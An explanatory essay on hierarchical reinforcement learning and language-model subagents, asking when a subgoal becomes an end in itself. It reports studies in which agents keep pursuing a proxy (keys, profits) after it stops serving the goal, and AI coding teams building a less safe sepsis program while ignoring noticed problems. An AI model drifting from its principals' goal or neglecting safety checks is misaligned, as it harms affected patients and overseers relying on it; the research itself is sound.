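Sharing the task reward cannot prevent a harm that the task reward leaves out. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, address this by having a language model write extra rewards from a person's instructions. The worker's reward becomes

r(s, o, a) = rᴵ(s, o, a) + h(s, o, a)

Here o is the current subtask, rᴵ is the usual reward for completing it, and h is the part that the language model writes as code. A similar term for the manager covers which subtasks to choose and in what order.

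In one test, a rescue agent had to deliver supplies and avoid hazardous areas while carrying them. On a measure of how well it followed the safety rule, where the best possible score was zero, the agent averaged −16.46 without the extra rewards and −0.69 with them. The task reward did not include the safety rule, so giving the worker a share of that reward would not have penalized it for breaking the rule.

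In a household simulation, the agent had to stay away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg, but not while handling apples. The average score was −23.38 without extra rewards and −3.75 with them. When the language model's code could not refer to the current subtask, it applied the penalty only when the agent picked up or put down an object, not on the way there, and the score fell to −35.20.

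These averages include only the generated rewards that still let the agent complete the task, so they overstate how reliable a single attempt would be. The method also depends on someone anticipating the harm. But the worker does not need to know why it is carrying an egg, and the manager can keep using the worker's skills for other deliveries.

### Choosing what to share

Giving the worker a modest share of the task reward is a sensible default when the task is fixed and reward is frequent, especially if the subgoals are too coarse to specify a good route. Director's ordinary tasks and the small grid both fit this description. HiMPo's gathering task is an exception because its immediate reward conflicts with what is best later. An advantage-based reward works better in that situation, provided the manager has learned which states are valuable.

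Strict reward hiding makes more sense when the task will change or when, as in Montezuma's Revenge, the worker must take many steps to reach the first task reward. It also makes it easier to see whether the manager is helping. If the subgoals are only rough hints and the worker can learn the whole task, shaping is the safer choice.

A designer can also split the task reward and give the worker only the part that stays the same from task to task. Ahilan and Dayan, for example, penalised their workers directly for collisions but left the choice of landmarks to the manager. A penalty for collisions or falling over doesn't tie a worker's skills to a particular target, so the worker can keep them when the target moves.

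## Has the subgoal become an end in itself?

The subgoal becomes an end in itself only in a limited sense. While a subgoal is in force, a strictly feudal worker earns reward only for carrying it out, so what the manager chose as a means is the worker's whole objective. But the manager soon replaces that subgoal, and training leaves the worker with a skill at carrying out whichever one comes next. Because the designer wrote the subgoal reward by hand, the worker is also poor evidence that learning alone can turn means into ends.

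### What would count as an end

People pursue an intrinsic goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps them get something else. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use money to show how an instrumental goal can become intrinsic, a process they call intrinsification. People want money for what it buys, but having it coincides so often with getting what they want that the brain comes to treat money itself as rewarding. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could do something similar to an AI agent that keeps adapting, if certain conditions often coincided with success. They call this part of their overview speculative, and it concerns individual agents and groups of agents, not a worker inside a hierarchy.

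One way to tell the two sorts of goal apart is to remove the purpose. On a sunny day, someone who wants an umbrella only to stay dry leaves it at home, but an umbrella collector still wants it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between what a system is optimised for and what it optimises for. A bottle cap is optimised for keeping water in, because a designer chose its shape for that purpose, but it doesn't optimise for anything. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. HIRO's worker may do no such search and may simply turn each combination of state and subgoal into torques. Calling the subgoal the worker's end therefore describes the reward that shaped the worker and the behaviour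 that results, but leaves open what happens inside the network.

### Why the subgoal looks like an end

A strictly feudal worker fails the umbrella test. If someone takes away the coin at mark 3, a worker sent to mark 4 still goes there for the same reward, and no amount of harm to the task would change its best policy.

*terminal vs instrumental*, a page on the forum LessWrong, uses "terminal" for what Hendrycks and colleagues call intrinsic. It defines a preference as terminal if it is derived locally, without looking at further consequences. The worker's case matches this definition because its reward depends only on where the cart is and which mark the manager named.

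The forum post *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* helps show what the worker lacks. Someone whose only aim in life is to bake a chocolate cake has to go out for cocoa powder. While getting it, they avoid smashing the eggs or wrecking the oven, because the cake needs those too. Once the cake is done, a wrecked oven no longer matters to them. Fetching the cocoa therefore has implicit limits that baking the cake does not.

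A strictly feudal worker sent for cocoa has none of these limits. Breaking eggs doesn't reduce its reward unless it slows the worker down, so the worker treats the cocoa as its final goal, as the baker treats the cake. A commenter on the post describes two ways to supply the missing limits. An agent can check each action against the final goal, but only if it has access to that goal, or it can make only local, reversible changes while pursuing the subgoal. A designer could build the second safeguard into a worker that sees only its subgoal, much as Ahilan and Dayan penalized their workers for collisions.

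Information hiding makes a subgoal more like an end in itself. The reason for the subgoal exists only in the manager's estimates, so if that reason stops applying, nothing changes at the worker's level.

The worker's skills also outlast the purpose they first served, as they did when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal in their maze. This is weaker evidence that the subgoal has become an end in itself. Someone who learned to drive for a job can still drive after leaving it, even if they never came to value driving for its own sake.

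### Why it does not last

The subgoal is an input to the worker, like the position of the cart, and the worker's lasting disposition is to follow whichever subgoal it is given. If the manager sets mark 4 as the subgoal and then mark −3, the worker heads for mark 4 and then turns round. Its reward doesn't favour finishing the trip to mark 4 once the subgoal has changed. When Vezhnevets and colleagues held a subgoal fixed in Seaquest, the submarine kept to one pattern of behaviour, and a different subgoal produced a different pattern.

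The same target can be a means in one task and the end in another. *HERAKLES* (2025) describes a system where a language model sets subgoals for a lower-level policy, and both levels draw on one shared set of goals. "Get wood" could be a step towards making a tool or the task itself, and the lower-level policy earns the same kind of reward either way. Whether a goal is a means depends on its place in the hierarchy, which a worker that sees only its subgoals can't observe.

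If the worker's return continues into the next goal interval, training can favour ending up in places where the manager tends to set easy subgoals. A worker that can stop at either of two spots that satisfy the current subgoal equally well would learn to choose the one that leads to an easier next subgoal. The worker would then have a lasting preference that isn't part of any single subgoal. The designer can remove this incentive by ending the worker's return whenever the manager sets a new subgoal.

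The manager can also drop a subgoal that does not pay, which limits the damage from a worker that treats means as ends. An example from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, shows how much this matters. A single agent moves between three states:

- The common state gives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε.
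- The instrumental state comes next and gives −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal state gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1%. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer then mistakenly gives the agent a reward of 1 in the instrumental state, where the true reward is −1. Staying there earns 1 per step, while going round earns only about 0.21. The agent therefore learns to stay there permanently, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

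Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little of a state's value as a stepping stone into its true reward has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also point out that designers often reward means to speed up learning. Feudal systems use subgoal rewards for the same reason, and a worker sent to the instrumental state would stay there too. But with a goal interval of ten steps, it could stay for at most ten steps, losing at most 10 in reward, before a manager that has learned from the true reward sent it on to collect 20.

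A reply to the cake post makes the similar point that, in minds in general, the part pursuing the final goal must be able to abort or modify the parts working on subgoals. HIRO's manager can do this only every ten steps, and only if its estimates are right.

Finally, intrinsification is supposed to happen through learning. Money becomes rewarding because the brain associates it with other rewards. Nachum and colleagues instead based the reward of HIRO's worker on its distance to the subgoal before training began. HIRO therefore shows what happens when designers treat a means as an end for one part of an agent, but it does not show that the part would have come to do so by itself.

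### Fixed skills and frozen managers

These arguments are strongest for a worker that accepts any subgoal and has a manager that is still learning. Suppose a coin that has always been at mark 5 moves permanently to mark −3. Once the manager learns to set mark −3 as the subgoal, the worker can go there without retraining.

A sub-policy trained for one fixed target has no input that could redirect it. An option that learned only to reach mark 5 will go there whenever the manager selects it. Its target is part of what it has learned, as with the shortest-path option that Sutton and colleagues trained to reach a hallway. Such a skill comes closer to having an end of its own. The manager can stop selecting it, but can use it for another purpose only if reaching mark 5 also serves that purpose.

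If the designer freezes the manager after training, the worker can still go anywhere, but a manager that cannot see the coin will keep setting mark 5 as the subgoal. From outside, mark 5 has become an end for the agent as a whole. The manager causes this, so training the worker further would only get the cart to mark 5 faster.

Parts of this arrangement exist in language-model agents. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) presents a system for text-based worlds with a planner and an executor. The planner learns by imitating example subgoals, then stays fixed while the executor keeps learning by trial and error. The planner reads new observations, so it can react to events that its examples prepared it for, but no task reward corrects it if it sets unhelpful subgoals.

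### Ends that learning produces by itself

Work on goal misgeneralisation offers better evidence that learning can turn a means into something like an end. An agent misgeneralises its goal when it stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues (2022) drew attention to the problem, and *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises some of the main experiments. In one, an agent needed keys to open chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still collected all the keys, although half of them were now useless.

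Nobody rewarded this agent for collecting keys, whereas HIRO's designers explicitly rewarded its worker based on distance. But the agent's behaviour doesn't prove that the network represents keys as a goal, because a habit of picking up any key in sight would look the same.

Hubinger and colleagues explain why training might favour such proxies. Working out how each action serves a distant objective takes a lot of computation, and training can avoid this by building in a nearer target that has usually served the objective. They give the example of a child who stubs a toe. Because evolution made pain matter directly, the child doesn't have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

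A manager saves its worker the same kind of effort by choosing the nearer target for it. But the manager chooses while the agent is acting and can choose differently next time, whereas training fixes a proxy in the network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues write about single networks and warn that their term for a learned optimiser, "mesa-optimizer", does not mean a subsystem or subagent, so applying their argument to feudal workers is an analogy.

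Their framework does apply directly to the worker's own network, which can learn the wrong version of its subgoal reward. If every mark the manager named in training also had a coin on it, a worker that can see coins might learn to roll to the nearest coin and ignore the subgoal. It would earn full reward until the manager sent it to a mark without a coin. So besides the gap the designer deliberately creates between the task reward and the subgoal reward, a feudal agent can develop an unnoticed gap between the subgoal reward and what the worker has learned to do.

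*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a remedy that could help with the second gap. The method seeks a policy that minimises the worst regret across training environments, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. In theory, this rules out a kind of goal misgeneralisation that training for average return allows. In grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training but did not always find the ideal policy. For the cart, such a method would concentrate on tracks with empty marks, where the coin-chasing worker does badly. It would not stop a strictly feudal worker from crossing tiles that lower only the task reward, because those tiles cause no regret under the worker's own reward.

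Some papers do discuss systems with more than one level. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents propose targets to themselves and a separate estimator rejects bad ones. This places the safeguard above the worker, like the reachability checks in HRAC. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the term "vertical alignment" for the requirement that subsystems' goals fit the goal of the whole system well enough. It notes that a higher-level goal does not always determine what lower levels do. Under strict reward hiding, vertical alignment depends entirely on which subgoals the manager chooses and how closely those subgoals specify the route.

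### Lead agents and subagents

In many language-model systems, a lead agent now splits up a task and hands the pieces to subagents. These systems resemble feudal hierarchies, but what a subagent is told and how it is rewarded can differ greatly from Dayan and Hinton's rules.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of lead agents, lists what a subagent receives when the lead agent creates it: a role, an underlying model, a set of tools, and a local context or prompt for its subtask. None of these has to include the overall task. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system in which each subagent gets a brief with a limited objective, the relevant evidence and any constraints still to be met. The subagent does not get the lead agent's full history, and it sends back only its final report. Park and Kwon's executor is closer to a feudal worker. It receives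 the current observation and the subgoal, while only the planner receives the task description. In two of their three environments, they also added a subgoal-level reward to train the executor separately.

Some systems have no separate worker. In *HiPER* (2026), a single language model decides whether to change the subgoal, writes the new one and chooses the action.

Systems also differ in how they train subagents. Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5 learned to direct up to 100 of them. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the lead agent was rewarded for performance, for working in parallel and for finishing. Wu and colleagues note that the subagents stayed frozen during this training, so no reward changed them. MATPO and WideSeek-R1 train both roles together.

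Wu and colleagues also train both roles, but they object to giving every subagent the same credit as the team. A misleading report can be part of a successful attempt, and a useful one can be part of a failure. Their system, LEAD-RL, first calculates a team advantage by comparing several attempts at the same question. If two of four attempts give the right answer, the advantage is about +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. A separate judge, which has the correct answer, then labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The label determines how much of the team's credit or blame the subagent receives:

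| Judge's label | Credit if the team succeeds | Credit if the team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The system then scales these numbers so that attempts with many subagents do not count for more. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, LEAD-RL was 2.49 percentage points more accurate than the same training with shared team credit. It also cut the number of sequential steps by 24.5%.

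This keeps only part of Dayan and Hinton's rule. A worker that reached the east door and found it locked would not be blamed for the failure, but it would not be rewarded for obeying either. The judge also rates how much a report helps with the research question, so completing the assignment is not enough. A subagent that did exactly what its brief asked could still get a neutral label and share the blame if the result wasn't useful.

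Reward hiding is also hard when one network acts as both lead agent and subagent, as in LEAD-RL, because training on the lead agent's success at the whole task changes the same weights that produce the subagent's behaviour.

More importantly, a language-model subagent can read and reason about a purpose, unlike HIRO's worker. Nothing in the coordinates (6, 5) indicates why the ant should go there. But if a manager's brief requests a company's founding date "to check whether it existed before the merger", the subagent can report that the merger never happened. If the brief omits the reason, the subagent may still guess one from its general knowledge. The manager therefore chooses what to hide when it writes the brief, and leaving information out may not fully hide it.

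Other designs leave the task reward in place, so the subgoal remains a means of earning it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes a language model that writes subgoals for an ordinary reinforcement learning policy and scores its progress. The scores serve as the potential in the reward-shaping method that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed, so bad scores can slow learning but do not change the best policy.

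Language-model agents can also carry an old subgoal forward in a way that HIRO's worker cannot. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a subagent gets a new role, prompt and set of tools with each assignment but keeps the record of its earlier work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether such a record can make an agent stray from its real goal. They told agents managing a simulated share portfolio to reduce emissions, but to maximise profits first as a step towards that goal. Once the fund reached a set size, the agents were supposed to sell the high-emission shares and buy cleaner ones.

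The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents tended to keep pursuing profits afterward. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most reliable of the four models, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though after the longest phase it sometimes failed to sell the old ones. These models are from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer ones and found that unclear instructions may explain some of the drift. GPT-5-Mini, for example, kept to its goal consistently when given a more forceful prompt.

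Arike and colleagues describe their test as a study of early signs of intrinsification, but the models' weights did not change during the runs. When the researchers kept the portfolio but cleared the record of the profit phase, drift no longer rose with the length of that phase. The models were most likely continuing a pattern in their context. A subgoal can outlive its purpose this way, but a designer can prevent it by starting each subagent with a fresh context.

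A subagent may understand a purpose and still not act on it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which a project manager split a programming task among eight coders. In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal if missed. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because even one that treated only true cases would cost about $1,445 per patient if it caught enough of them to meet the safety goal.

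Teams built less safe programs than single agents. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 36 points lower for Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole system. When they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's responsibility.

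Srinivasan and colleagues trained none of the agents and gave none of them a subgoal reward, so their study did not test reward hiding. The same model behaved differently when it had a narrower assignment. A document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system helped only modestly and inconsistently when used alone. The most reliable remedy combined that document with a coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any part of it.
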